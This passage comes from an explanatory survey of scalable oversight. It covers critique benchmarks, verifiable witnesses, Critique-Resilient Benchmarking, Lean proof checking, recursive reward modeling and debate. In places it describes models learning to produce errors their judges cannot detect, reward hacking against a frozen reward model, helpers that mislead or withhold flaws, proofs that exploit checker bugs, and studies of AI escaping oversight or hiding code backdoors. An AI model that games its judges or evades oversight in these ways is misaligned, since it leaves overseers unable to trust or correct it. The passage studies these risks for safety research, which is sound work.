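The Python dataset tests critiques of critiques. GPT-4 argued both for and against each of 648 programs, and programmers recorded the flaws in its arguments. Flaws were hardest to identify in arguments that reached the right verdict by faulty reasoning. The best model named the recorded flaw in 40% of these, and a second human annotator did so in 26%. In most of these cases, only one of the two annotators had noticed any flaw, so the recorded flaw was often one person's opinion.

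*ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides a similar reference for university mathematics. Experts with doctoral-level training annotated 888 proofs that models had written. They recorded the first fatal error, which invalidates the proof, and any recoverable errors before it, which a small correction would fix. In one attempted proof that a circle has the shortest perimeter for its area, the expert marked a sign convention in step 5 as recoverable. The fatal error came in step 9, which treats the only candidate for a minimum as the minimum without showing that a minimum exists.

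Models then judged the proofs and explained their verdicts, and another model compared the explanations with the experts' notes. A claimed error counts as correct only if it concerns the same step as an expert's note, gives essentially the same reason, and is supported by the text of the proof. Claims about steps the experts did not mark count as false, except after the fatal error, because the experts could stop recording there. The notes make the comparison easy, and the model that made it agreed with human experts 96.7% of the time.

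Finding the errors is much harder. GPT-5.5 rejected 73% of the invalid proofs, but its score on them fell to 55% when its reasons were also graded. Even the 55% overstates how often it found the error, because rejecting an invalid proof for the wrong reason still earns half credit. The best overall score, which weights valid and invalid proofs equally, was 76 out of 100 for verdicts alone and 65 with explanations.

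### Who vouches for the reference

When a critique is rated against a known flaw, the verdict depends on whoever planted or recorded the flaw. Planted flaws require relatively little trust in that person, who has to know only that one change breaks the code. A test can sometimes confirm this. Recchia and colleagues ran every corrupted Python program against its original tests and kept only the programs that failed.

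To find natural flaws, the expert has to judge the whole answer, the same task that was too hard for the judge. In the medical dataset, the researchers set aside 97 of the 319 questions as unreliable because neither clinician chose the official answer. On the rest, the two clinicians gave the same answer only 52% of the time. In CELS, reviewers were split over 890 of 4,843 sentences (18%), and the researchers also left those out of the tests. Dropping disputed cases makes a reference more reliable, but it leaves the cases that experts find easier to judge.

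The people who supply the reference may not be independent of the critics either. The experts who annotated proofs for Kong and colleagues could see models' assessments of the same proofs, though they were told not to trust them by default. People readily accept a model's answer when they find nothing against it, so some of the models' mistakes may have entered the reference. The contractors who planted bugs for CriticGPT typically rated critiques made from their own descriptions of the bugs higher than independent raters did. A more experienced contractor reviewed a median of 14% of each person's tasks, and the researchers accepted the rest without review.

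Tests can also give a wrong reference. Mahmud found that in six of 120 pairs, the supposedly buggy design behaved the same as the correct one and had failed only because of quirks in the simulation. Those six pairs accounted for half the bugs the models seemed to miss.

If no expert can judge an answer, nobody can record its natural flaws. People can still plant flaws in it, but only ones they understand. McAleese and colleagues call critique only the first step of recursive reward modeling, in which models also help people evaluate the critiques.

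Even when a reference exists, critics can give reasons to doubt it. All 12 models disagreed with the label on one of Mahmud's designs because the supposedly correct design did not match the specification. To discover this, someone had to judge the models' objections without relying on the reference.

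## Critiques that carry their own evidence

A reference flaw helps only if somebody already knows what is wrong with the answer. A critic that finds a new flaw must supply its own evidence, which the judge needs to be able to check without judging the whole answer. Such evidence is a witness, which *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines as something that certifies an error and that a judge can verify from a local excerpt of the answer.

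CriticGPT correctly commented that users could get past the check in the "/safedir" function "by naming directories similarly", but it didn't include an example path. The judge still has to think of such a name and work out what the check does with it. If the comment included the path "/safedir_backup/passwords.txt", the judge could run the function on it instead.

Running code can also settle disputes that a contractor's note can't. A rater who had only the note about similar names couldn't tell which of the critic's two complaints about links was true. Suppose the version of the function that uses `realpath` is called `open_safe`, and the disk holds the file "/safedir_backup/passwords.txt". Then this code tests the claim about similar names and one of the claims about links:

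```python
os.symlink("/etc", "/safedir/shortcut")

for path in ["/safedir_backup/passwords.txt", "/safedir/shortcut/passwd"]:
    try:
        open_safe(path)
        print(path, "opened")
    except FileAccessError:
        print(path, "refused")
```

The function opens the first file and refuses the second, so a judge who doesn't know what `realpath` does can still accept the claim about similar names and reject the claim that a link to "/etc" gets through.

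The remaining claim was that someone could swap the file for a link between the check and the call to `open`. That gap is very short, so an attack that fails a thousand times might work on the next try. A judge who tries it repeatedly without success has to leave the claim unresolved, even though it is true.

A successful test also means the judge doesn't have to assess objections. In the original dispute, someone argued that `abspath` cleans up the path and so keeps users inside the folder. Rebutting that takes some knowledge of Python. But once the test opens the forbidden file, the judge can see that the function is unsafe without finding the flaw in the objection.

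The judge still has to trust that the task forbids files outside the folder, that the function behaves the same way on the real server, and that the test does what it appears to do. A test written by the critic could print "opened" whatever happens. But ten lines of test code are much easier to read than a whole program.

### Other kinds of witness

A counterexample shows that a general claim is false, just as a failing input shows that a program has a bug. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is about polynomial maps, which use polynomial formulas to send each point to another point. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches small volumes near each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first one.

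In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample that Anthropic's model Claude had found. The Chinese news site 观察者网, in *87年的数学猜想被AI轻松推翻，意味着什么* (2026), gives the formulas. The map sends $(x, y, z)$ to $(P, Q, R)$, where

$$
\begin{aligned}
P &= (1+xy)^3 z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy)\\
Q &= y + 3x(1+xy)^2 z + 3xy^2(4+3xy)\\
R &= 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z
\end{aligned}
$$

The determinant is $-2$ everywhere, as a computer algebra program can confirm. Yet the map sends both $(0, 0, -\tfrac14)$ and $(1, -\tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$ to $(-\tfrac14, 0, 0)$, so it has no inverse. Anyone can check this by hand, without knowing how Claude found the formulas or why the conjecture went unproved for 87 years. The judge has to trust the algebra program and the statement of the conjecture.

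A counterexample to a lemma, an intermediate claim in a proof, shows that the lemma is false, but the proof may need only a weaker version of the lemma that is true.

An exact quotation is even easier to check, because the judge only has to search for the words. McAleese and colleagues had CriticGPT attach each comment to a passage quoted from the answer. A matching quotation proves that the answer contains those words, but not that they are wrong. To show that a summary misreports a story, the critic also needs to quote the story, and the judge has to trust that the surrounding text doesn't change the meaning.

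Sometimes a quotation helps the answer's defender instead. If a critic objects that nothing in a story suggests the woman is angry, no quotation can prove the objection, but a line in which she slams a door and swears might refute it.

A contradiction between two lines shows that at least one of them is wrong, though not which. Suppose a medical report lists 12 of 40 patients as improved and later gives the improvement rate as 35%. Since 12 of 40 is 30%, the judge can spot a problem without any medical knowledge. But this assumes both lines are about the same patients. If six patients dropped out and the later figure excludes them, the rate is 12 of 34, or 35%.

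### Critique-Resilient Benchmarking

Marro and colleagues used this idea to build Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, a method for comparing models. They expect AI models to become so capable that people can no longer write hard enough questions or grade the answers, so they designed the method to work without an answer key. Models write the questions, answer them and criticise each other's answers, and people decide only whether a specific criticism is right.

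The central operation is a check by a verifier $V$, the judge:

$$\text{Check}_V(w;\, q, a, B) \in \{\text{upheld},\ \text{rejected},\ \text{unresolved}\}$$

Here $w$ is the witness, $q$ the question, $a$ the answer and $B$ the budget, meaning the time and effort available. The verifier must be sound, meaning it never upholds an invalid witness. An answer counts as correct if a given set of critics, working within the budget, produces no critique that the verifier upholds. Correctness is therefore relative to the critics, the verifier and the budget, and a stronger critic might later find an error in an answer that had counted as correct.

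A critic can complain that the answer contains an error, that the question is faulty, or that the answer is too obscure to check. The evidence for the last complaint is a specific gap, such as a major claim without justification. Without this third option, a model could win by writing proofs that nobody can follow.

Marro and colleagues tried the method on mathematics with eight models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus:

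1. Each model wrote one question, with its own answer, in each of 44 areas of mathematics. That made 352 questions.
2. The other seven models looked for faults in the question and in its author's answer. A single upheld critique removed the question.
3. Each of the other seven models answered the question, for a total of 2,464 candidate answers.
4. The question's author either accepted an answer or criticised it. The two models could then argue for up to five turns each.
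5. The six uninvolved models voted on the critique. If they were unanimous, their verdict stood. Otherwise a person with a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science decided.

The researchers then estimated each model's strength much as chess ratings do. If $\beta$ is the answering model's strength and $\theta$ is the question's difficulty, the probability that the answer survives is

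$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta - \theta)}}.$$

Removing the faulty questions left 271, with 1,897 pairings of a question and an answering model. The question writers accepted 1,201 answers and criticised about 620. The panel of models unanimously upheld 566 of those critiques and rejected 10, and 44 went to people.

One disputed critique concerned an answer that confused two measures of an operator's size. The answering model admitted the mistake. GPT-3.5 explained that the critique was valid but still voted for the defender.

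People also decided 142 other claims, mostly from trial runs and earlier attempts to write valid questions. The work took about 90 hours. If that covers all 186 claims, each took roughly half an hour on average, so an expert can need that long to decide even a narrow claim about one step.

The resulting ranking correlates well with scores on three mathematics competitions from 2025 (0.82 to 0.85). It also barely changed when a single model replaced the human judges. Even with GPT-3.5 as judge, the order of the eight models stayed the same, and with any other model at most two adjacent models swapped places. Marro and colleagues conclude that judging a critique is easier than answering the question.

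This is weaker evidence than it looks, because people had decided only 44 of the 1,897 results that went into the ranking. If the weaker models replaced only those people, the models could have made many mistakes without changing the order much.

### Surviving critique does not make an answer correct

A sound check can show an answer is wrong, but failing to find a valid critique can't show it is right. Marro and colleagues acknowledge that their method is sound if the verifier is, but not complete. How much we learn when an answer survives critique depends on how often the critics miss errors and how often the answers are wrong to begin with.

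GPT-5.4, a stronger model than any of the eight, considered only 15.7% of GPT-3.5's answers correct. Suppose critics catch 95% of wrong answers and never refute a right one. Then the share of GPT-3.5's surviving answers that are right would be

$$\frac{0.157}{0.157 + 0.843 \times 0.05} \approx 0.79.$$

About one surviving answer in five would still be wrong. For a model that is right 97% of the time, the same critics would leave only about one wrong in 650 surviving answers.

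To find wrong answers that critics had missed, the researchers had GPT-5.4 compare pairs of unrefuted answers to the same question. Of 3,779 pairs, 160 (4.23%) contradicted each other, so at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong. The contradiction rate was 14% to 18% among pairs that included an answer by GPT-3.5, but at most 0.4% among the four strongest models.

Marro and colleagues take this as a sign that fewer wrong answers survive as critics improve. But the comparison varies the models that answered, not the critics. The rate could be low among strong models because they make fewer mistakes or because they make the same ones. Two answers can agree and both be wrong, so contradictions give only a minimum for the number of surviving errors.

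The experiment also applied the definition less strictly to answers than to questions. All seven other models could criticise the answer written by the question's author, but only that author criticised each later answer. If a judge saw that an answer was wrong but the critic had named the wrong error, the critique failed under the rules and the answer won. This makes sense for rating critiques, but it counts an answer known to be flawed as a success.

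The experiment also doesn't establish that the verifier was sound. The judging models were instructed to treat a concession by the defender as confirmation of the critique, so a defender that concedes too easily can get a false critique upheld. The human experts could use any tool, including language models, to understand the disputed mathematics. This is reasonable, but a human verdict may then depend on a model's verdict, which someone would have to check.

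The researchers' measure of critic reliability has a similar problem, because it uses GPT-5.4's verdicts as the standard. The eight models' verdicts on critiques matched GPT-5.4's 88% to 96% of the time. GPT-3.5 reached 95% despite answering so few questions correctly, and Marro and colleagues infer that catching errors is much easier than avoiding them.

However, their figures suggest that nearly all the critiques in this comparison were valid. The F1 score they report for each model is almost exactly $2a/(1+a)$, where $a$ is the agreement rate. For GPT-3.5, an agreement rate of 0.953 gives the reported score of 0.976. The formula holds when the model and GPT-5.4 never both reject a flaw. If they never did, a judge that upheld every critique would agree with GPT-5.4 about as often as these models did. A better test would take the right verdicts from something other than a model. It would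 also include many false critiques, because a judge has to be able to reject those.

### Formal proof

A formal proof can show that a mathematical claim is correct, whereas most witnesses can show only that an answer has a flaw. Every step in the proof follows from the foundations of mathematics by a basic rule of logic, so a program can check them all. People could in theory do this by hand, but *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that the number of steps generally makes a computer necessary.

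On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language for formal proofs. No person could have judged it by reading it. Yet a day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct on four grounds:

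1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is right. It comes from Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, and experts had examined it carefully.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement and not some other one. Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version.
4. The proof is valid. Several checking programs accepted it, including some that other people had written in different programming languages.

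Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files compile and that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. This rules out an extra assumption hidden in the code.

The checkers for the Riemann proof don't depend on who wrote it or how long it is, and they would reject it if any step were false, whether or not Claude was confident in it. The proof shows that Marro and colleagues were wrong to argue that if an AI-written formal proof is too long for people to inspect, we have to trust the AI system we wanted to evaluate.

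The checkers can have bugs, though. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar used AI to produce a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing odd numbers $n$ with $3n+1$. Lean's kernel, the core program that checks proofs, accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the proof exploited two unrelated bugs, one in each program. The nanoda bug already had a fix, and Lean's developers wrote one for the kernel an hour after the report.

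Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubts that independent checkers add much, since he knows of no case where one caught an error that a kernel had missed. De Moura replies that fooling both programs still took two distinct bugs, and that people should use current versions of each. But two checkers offer less protection against someone who deliberately looks for an invalid proof that both will accept, because a single proof can exploit unrelated bugs in each.

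Lean's developers have since added a checker called con-leche, with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem. Claude wrote both the checker and its proof under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. De Moura (2026) notes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the proof depends on Lean's official kernel, which checked it, and on the assumption that set theory is consistent. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could also have bugs, so there is a second version in another programming language. The regress therefore ends with some trusted software and a basic assumption of mathematics. These are much better foundations than one judge's opinion, because thousands of other proofs depend on them and anyone can rerun the checks.

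Most people won't rerun the checks. *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) calls believing a result because Lean accepted it "basically an appeal to authority". That is true, but the authority is unusually easy to challenge. Rubinstein, for example, published the scripts for his checks.

### Whether the statement means what people meant

No checker can tell whether the formal statement is what people meant to prove. For the Riemann hypothesis, that takes surprisingly little reading. Mathlib's version amounts to this, where $\zeta$ is the Riemann zeta function and $s$ is any complex number:

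$$\zeta(s) = 0,\quad s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \dots\},\quad s \neq 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac12$$

Leaving out the condition about negative even numbers would make the statement false, because $\zeta(-2) = 0$ and the real part of $-2$ isn't $\tfrac12$. The condition $s \neq 1$ is there because the zeta function has no value at 1, but functions in Lean need a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one.

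Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* recounts that David Loeffler first announced a version without this condition, and two colleagues pointed out the problem. If the assigned value had been 0, the omission would have made the statement trivially false. The value is about $-0.977$, so the omission did no harm, but it took a person to notice it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described the formal statement well before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof.

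Other statements are easier to get wrong. The Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. A reader who knows Lean would quickly spot the error. But the formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which another AI system proved, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully, and considered the existence of the proof the best evidence that the statement was right.

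Sometimes the formal statement is correct but isn't the main claim. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of their theorems came with Lean code. According to Xena, in about 38 of those cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't said that it did, but a judge who saw only that Lean had accepted the code could easily assume it did.

A formal proof also doesn't settle every critique of a written proof. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) distinguish proving a theorem in Lean from translating a written argument faithfully into Lean. An AI system can prove the theorem by changing the argument until Lean accepts it. They found that OpenAI's formal proof of a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, doesn't correspond to the written proof. So a critic could be right that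 a step in the written proof fails, even though the theorem is true.

Rubinstein tried to explain the Riemann proof to human readers. By 22 November his working draft, which he wrote with the help of three AI systems, ran to 265 pages and still depended on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't fully prove. People already knew that the theorem was true, but a critique of his explanation would have needed a separate judgment.

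### Where witnesses are scarce

Many critiques concern things that no short test can settle, such as how much a flaw matters. For example, a critic who says a summary should mention that the story is set in a video game can quote the story to prove the setting, but the quotation doesn't prove that the summary needed to mention it.

The evidence needed to check a forecast often arrives after a critique of it has to be judged. If an answer predicts that a new bus line will carry 10,000 passengers a day by 2030, a critic who expects 6,000 may have good reasons, but the judge can't count the passengers yet. If the answer gives the prediction only a 70% chance, even the count in 2030 won't show whether the critic was right to object, since unlikely outcomes sometimes happen. A long record of forecasts can reveal a poor forecaster without showing that this particular forecast was unreasonable.

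A witness may not help at all on matters of taste. A critic can quote the last line of a poem and call it sentimental, and the judge can confirm that the quotation is accurate but disagree with the criticism. Marro and colleagues tested their method only on mathematics, and they caution against extending it to areas such as creative writing, ethics and policy analysis, where people dispute what counts as correct.

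Even in code, some bugs can't be seen in a short excerpt. Suppose one part of a program locks file A and waits for file B, while another locks B and waits for A. Each part looks fine on its own, but with the wrong timing, both wait forever. A test may catch this only once in a million runs. To confirm the bug by reading, the judge has to understand both parts and every way they can overlap, which in a large program can mean understanding most of the code.

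Training could make such cases more common. If developers reward a model whenever its answers survive critique, they reward errors that critics can't give evidence of as much as correct answers. Marro and colleagues warn that models might learn to construct errors that a judge with limited resources can't detect. A long argument may not even contain a particular step that a critic can show to be false.

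## Recursive reward modeling: training helpers to judge helpers

When no short test can settle a critique, the judge could ask another model for help. But that model may also be wrong, so people need a way to train it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a paper from DeepMind, proposes a plan called recursive reward modeling. People first train a helper whose work they can judge alone, then use it to judge a more capable helper, and continue until they can judge the task they care about.

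### The scheme step by step

Each round uses ordinary reward modeling, as in RLHF, and the rounds build on each other like this:

1. People train a model $A_1$ with ratings they give without help.
2. People train $A_2$ on a harder task. $A_1$ helps them rate its work, for example by summarising material or solving a sub-problem.
3. $A_2$ helps people rate $A_3$, and so on.

$A_1$'s task is to help people judge $A_2$'s work, not to do an easier version of $A_2$'s task. Leike and colleagues imagine training a model to write fantasy novels. The training would be slow because somebody would have to read a whole novel to rate it. Helpers could summarise the plot, check the grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the prose. People would train these helpers by reward modeling too.

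With critiques, the base task is answering, one helper criticises answers, and another criticises critiques. Training runs in the reverse order, starting with the critic of critiques. Suppose people can't tell whether critiques of functions like the one that guards "/safedir" are valid, but they can judge objections to those critiques. Developers would first train a model to write such objections. People could then use its help to rate critiques, which would train the critic, and use the critic's help to rate functions, which would train the model that writes them. In the notation above, the critic of critiques is $A_1$, the critic is $A_2$ and the programmer is $A_3$.

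The regress therefore ends with people who judge $A_1$ without help. They don't have to judge everything $A_1$ writes later, as long as what it learned from their ratings carries over to new cases.

### Why each level has to be easier to judge

Leike and colleagues require each helper's task to be simpler and narrower than the task it supports. Saunders and colleagues instead require the help to be easier to evaluate than the work it helps to evaluate. Help can meet the first condition without meeting the second. For example, a plot summary is much easier to write than a novel, but somebody still has to read the novel to check the summary properly.

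Leike and colleagues expect the scheme to work if judging is easier than producing. The reasoning can be written out as follows. Let $P$ be the effort of producing something and $E$ the effort of judging it, and suppose that some help $h$ does part of the work of judging $x$. Then

$$E(h) < P(h) \le E(x).$$

The first inequality is the assumption applied to the help. The second holds because part of a job takes no more effort than the whole job. So the help is easier to judge than $x$, and the same reasoning applies at the next level down.

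The weak point is $E(h) < P(h)$, which Leike and colleagues assume for many tasks but not all. Their exception is a yes-or-no question, where checking a bare "yes" can take as much work as answering. They say the assumption holds again once people ask for an explanation. A critique is such an explanation, but a false critique can be easy to write and hard to refute.

Even if every level is easier than the one above, the difficulty could fall by less each time and level off above what people can judge alone. Then there would be no task on which to train $A_1$.

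Leike's talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* supports the assumption with everyday examples. Spectators can tell who is winning a match that they couldn't play themselves, and buyers can choose between phones that they couldn't build. Leike admits there are exceptions, and the phone example suggests one, since a buyer can't easily tell whether a phone leaks data. The 2018 paper's example is peer review, in which reviewers assess research that they might not have been able to do. But different reviewers of a submission raise few of the same points, so even if they reach a verdict easily, it may not be the right one.

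There is also an argument from logic that the scheme could cover a very wide range of tasks. When people judge alone, they can handle problems of the form "find an $x$ that passes this check". With a critic, they can handle

$$\exists x\, \forall y\; S(x, y),$$

which means that some answer $x$ survives every critique $y$. People only have to judge whether one answer survives one critique, and the critic searches for the critique that does the most damage. Each further helper adds another "for every" or "there is". Leike and colleagues point out that mathematicians can write nearly every statement they care about with a finite number of these. But the analogy assumes that the critic finds a damaging critique whenever there is one, and real critics miss many.

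### Summaries of books that the judges had not read

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) built an early version of the scheme at OpenAI. They trained GPT-3 to summarise novels averaging more than 100,000 words. A program cut each book into passages for the model to summarise. The model then summarised groups of these summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book.

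People wrote example summaries and compared pairs of the model's summaries at each level. They judged each summary only against the text the model had been given, which above the lowest level consisted of other summaries, so nobody had to read the book. Wu and colleagues estimate that each piece of feedback would otherwise have cost over 50 times as much.

They consider this a form of recursive reward modeling if the lower summaries are meant to help people judge the higher ones. It is a simple form, because a fixed program divides up the work and every level has the same kind of task.

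To test the result, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated summaries of it. The best model got 6 out of 7 for over 5% of its summaries and 5 out of 7 for over 15%, but on average its summaries were much worse than human ones. Summaries of whole books also scored lower than the summaries at any single level, because they contained mistakes from all the levels.

For example, in a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the main character's hand, meaning for a dance. The model saw only that passage and wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage". A judge at the next level sees this summary, so a new summary that repeats the proposal looks accurate. The judge could trace the claim back to the original passage, which Wu and colleagues count as an advantage of the method, but nothing in the summary gives the judge a reason to check.

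Information can also be lost even when every summary is reasonable for its length. If a character's resentment builds up through dozens of small details, each may be too minor for a chapter summary, so the final summary leaves out a major theme of the book.

Training at the higher levels was difficult. A model trained on only the first group of passages and the summary above them did about as well as one trained on all levels. The last large model trained on all levels was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues suspect that errors compounded, and that training the higher levels on older models' summaries hurt because those summaries differed from the new model's. These results come from one 2021 system, so they don't show that deeper training fails in general.

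### From critics to critics of critics

Saunders and colleagues proposed a version of recursive reward modeling for critiques. The next step would be to train the answering model on ratings from people who had seen critiques. Developers could then treat critiquing as the base task and train assistants for it, which Saunders and colleagues call "critiquers of critiquers". Their model had already learned from about 42,000 examples to predict whether a critique of a summary is valid and helpful, but its predictions don't include reasons that a judge could examine.

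Two years later, McAleese and colleagues wrote that they did not know when a further step would be appropriate, or whether critiques would work for recursive reward modeling. They also had not tested the step before it, which would have required training one model on ratings made with CriticGPT's help and another on ratings made without it. That was too expensive, so they assumed that contractors who catch more bugs produce better training data. They note that this could be wrong because a critic may remove some human biases but introduce new, consistent ones.

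Critiques did change ratings. When contractors looked again at supposedly flawless answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, they said in 24% of cases that its critique substantially lowered the rating. When they rerated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. Part of the difference may be because CriticGPT picked out the worse answers.

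Since then, critiques have become part of many reward models. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes how developers first prompted models to write a critique before giving a verdict, then trained them on examples, and more recently turned to reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can compute. The program typically checks whether the model preferred the same answer as people did, so a bad critique earns the full reward if it happens to lead to the right verdict.

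*EnGRICH* (2026) uses critiques written by people to improve such models. It measures the quality of a model's critiques by having GPT-5.5 turn human feedback on a pair of answers into a checklist and count how many of the model's claims match it. One model therefore judges another's critiques, but it compares them with a human reference instead of writing critiques of its own. DeepSeekMath-V2, a system that writes mathematical proofs, does have two working levels, because a meta-verifier checks the flaws that another model reports.

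### How errors add up

Leike and colleagues leave open whether a helper's mistakes lead to larger mistakes in the next model or whether training can dampen them. A simple illustration, with invented numbers, shows what this depends on. Let $e_k$ be the error rate at level $k$:

$$e_k = b + c\,e_{k-1}, \qquad e_0 = 0.$$

Here $b$ is the rate at which the judge slips without any fault of the helper, and $c$ is the share of the helper's errors that pass through to the next level. With $b = 0.02$, the error rates are:

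| Level | $c = 0.5$ | $c = 0.9$ | $c = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 3% | 3.8% | 4% |
| 3 | 3.5% | 5.4% | 6% |
| 5 | 3.9% | 8.2% | 10% |
| 10 | 4.0% | 13% | 20% |

If $c$ is below 1, the error rate settles at $b/(1-c)$. That is 4% for $c = 0.5$ but 20% for $c = 0.9$, ten times the judge's own rate. If $c = 1$, the error rate grows by two percentage points per level for as long as this model applies.

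The value of $c$ depends mainly on whether the judge can catch the helper's mistakes. If a critic falsely claims that a link to "/etc" gets past the check, and supplies a test, the judge can run the test and reject the claim, so $c$ is close to 0 for such errors. If the critic overlooks that someone could swap a file before the call to `open`, the judge has no claim to check and will probably miss the problem too. So $c$ is likely to be higher for missed flaws than for invented ones.

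McAleese and colleagues found that contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques ended up with fewer invented problems and nitpicks than CriticGPT, but more than contractors who worked alone, so some of the critic's errors got past them. In the book study, $c$ was high by design, because judges compared each summary only with the ones below it.

The value of $c$ can even exceed 1, because training rewards a model for exploiting its judge's mistakes. If a helper overlooks one rare kind of bug, the next model may learn to produce that bug often. Leike and colleagues describe a similar problem in Atari games. When an agent trained against a reward model that no longer received human feedback, its score from the reward model rose while its actual game score collapsed. Their remedy is to keep collecting feedback during training so that people can correct such loopholes, but this only works for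 loopholes people notice.

The values of $b$ and $c$ may also change from level to level. Recchia and colleagues warn that helpers may present more flawed reasoning on questions that are harder for the judge. A method could then look reliable in tests on easier questions and fail on harder ones.

Leike and colleagues suggest using several helpers to reduce errors. How well that works depends on whether the helpers make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three helpers misses 20% of flaws. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same flaw only 0.8% of the time. But if half of each helper's misses come from a blind spot that all three share, all three miss the same flaw at least 10% of the time, and adding more helpers with that blind spot won't lower that minimum.

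Helpers are likely to share blind spots when they are copies of one model, an option that Leike and colleagues mention. Saunders and colleagues trained a single model as both critic and answerer, so the critic is likewise unlikely to detect a mistake that the answerer doesn't. Adding another level of the same model wouldn't help with such a mistake, but running the code might.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, study a related scheme in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one. Its rule is harsher because the whole chain fails if any step fails, so the chain's probability of success is the product of the probabilities for each step. Adding steps narrows each gap in ability but also adds chances to fail.

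Which effect matters more depends on whether overseeing is easier than evading oversight. Engels and colleagues measure ability in Elo points, the units of chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Suppose the final model is 400 points more capable than the first overseer. If neither side has an advantage at equal capability, their formula gives a 9% chance that oversight succeeds with one step and 6% with two. If the overseer has a 400-point advantage at equal capability, the chance is 50% with one step, 58% with two and 56% with three.

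They also fitted the formula to results from four games between language models. For a 400-point gap, the estimated chance of success was 9.4% for stopping an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis, 10.0% for spotting backdoors in code, 13.5% for the party game Mafia and 51.7% for judging debates, where guessing would succeed 50% of the time. These figures are for models told to evade oversight, so they are weak evidence about ordinary mistakes. The experiments covered only single steps, and Engels and colleagues note that real steps may depend on each other in ways that make errors grow or shrink.

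### Doubts and replies

Leike and colleagues argue, by analogy with proof by induction, that if the first helper behaves as intended and errors stay bounded, each later model should too. The post *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* objects that this is somewhat circular, because each system counts as safe only if its assistant was safe, and "we don't have the base case for the induction".

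Recursive reward modeling starts with a helper whose work people can judge without assistance. That is a reasonable check on the work they judge, but it doesn't show that the helper will be as reliable on cases nobody can check, where it could also mislead people unnoticed.

The same post suggests a partial safeguard: have people judge a system both with and without AI help, and deploy it only if they find it safe in both cases. A misleading helper then can't persuade people to approve a system they would have rejected on their own. But it can still withhold the flaws it was meant to help with, those that people wouldn't have found by themselves.

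A helper may also mislead unintentionally, because people reward help that convinces them. Planted flaws reduce this problem because raters know the flaw is real before they read a critique. Debate, the adversarial alternative, gives a misleading model an opponent that is rewarded for exposing it.

Another doubt is whether hard tasks break down into easier ones. Wu and colleagues illustrate the idea with a research report on climate change, which they divide into questions such as how effective it is to reduce food waste and how to get nations to cooperate. The food waste question is much narrower than the original, but the one about cooperation may be just as hard to judge. Wu and colleagues call it an open question how many natural tasks can be divided this way.

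Whoever divides up the judging must also not leave anything out. If no helper checks a novel for plagiarism, training does nothing to discourage plagiarism. Leike and colleagues propose that one model list the aspects to check and another criticise the list for what it omits. People can easily confirm that a list omits plagiarism, but they can't easily confirm that it omits nothing else.

Some dangers may be unknown to everyone who writes or criticises such a list. *reflections on the feasibility of scalable oversight* mentions the suspicion that mercury poisoning killed Isaac Newton, and argues that an advanced AI may work in fields where people can die from mechanisms they don't know about. A helper that knew about the mechanism could warn them. This is the best reply to the objection, but the helper must know of the danger, report it, and be able to give people evidence they can check.

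In 2018, Leike and colleagues wanted methods that would keep working for superhuman systems and considered anything less a stopgap, though they stressed that success was not guaranteed. Some researchers who support this kind of work now doubt that it will scale to arbitrarily capable models. They hope it will work for models at or somewhat above human level, which could then help develop better methods. This goal is easier to defend, because people can still check much of what such models do.

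With each added level, people do less of the judging and rely more on helpers. Supporters reply that the helpers improve along with the models they help to judge. But a more capable critic is only useful to the judge if it can explain the flaws it detects. In experiments on summaries by Saunders and colleagues, the gap between detecting flaws and explaining them did not shrink as models got larger.

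## Debate: critiques answered by critiques until a judge can decide

In recursive reward modeling, people have to notice a helper's mistakes themselves or train another helper to find them. Debate gives that job to an opponent. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two models to argue with each other in front of a human judge. Debate cuts off the regress by limiting the number of statements in advance, and the judge decides at the end. In the simplest version, the game goes like this:

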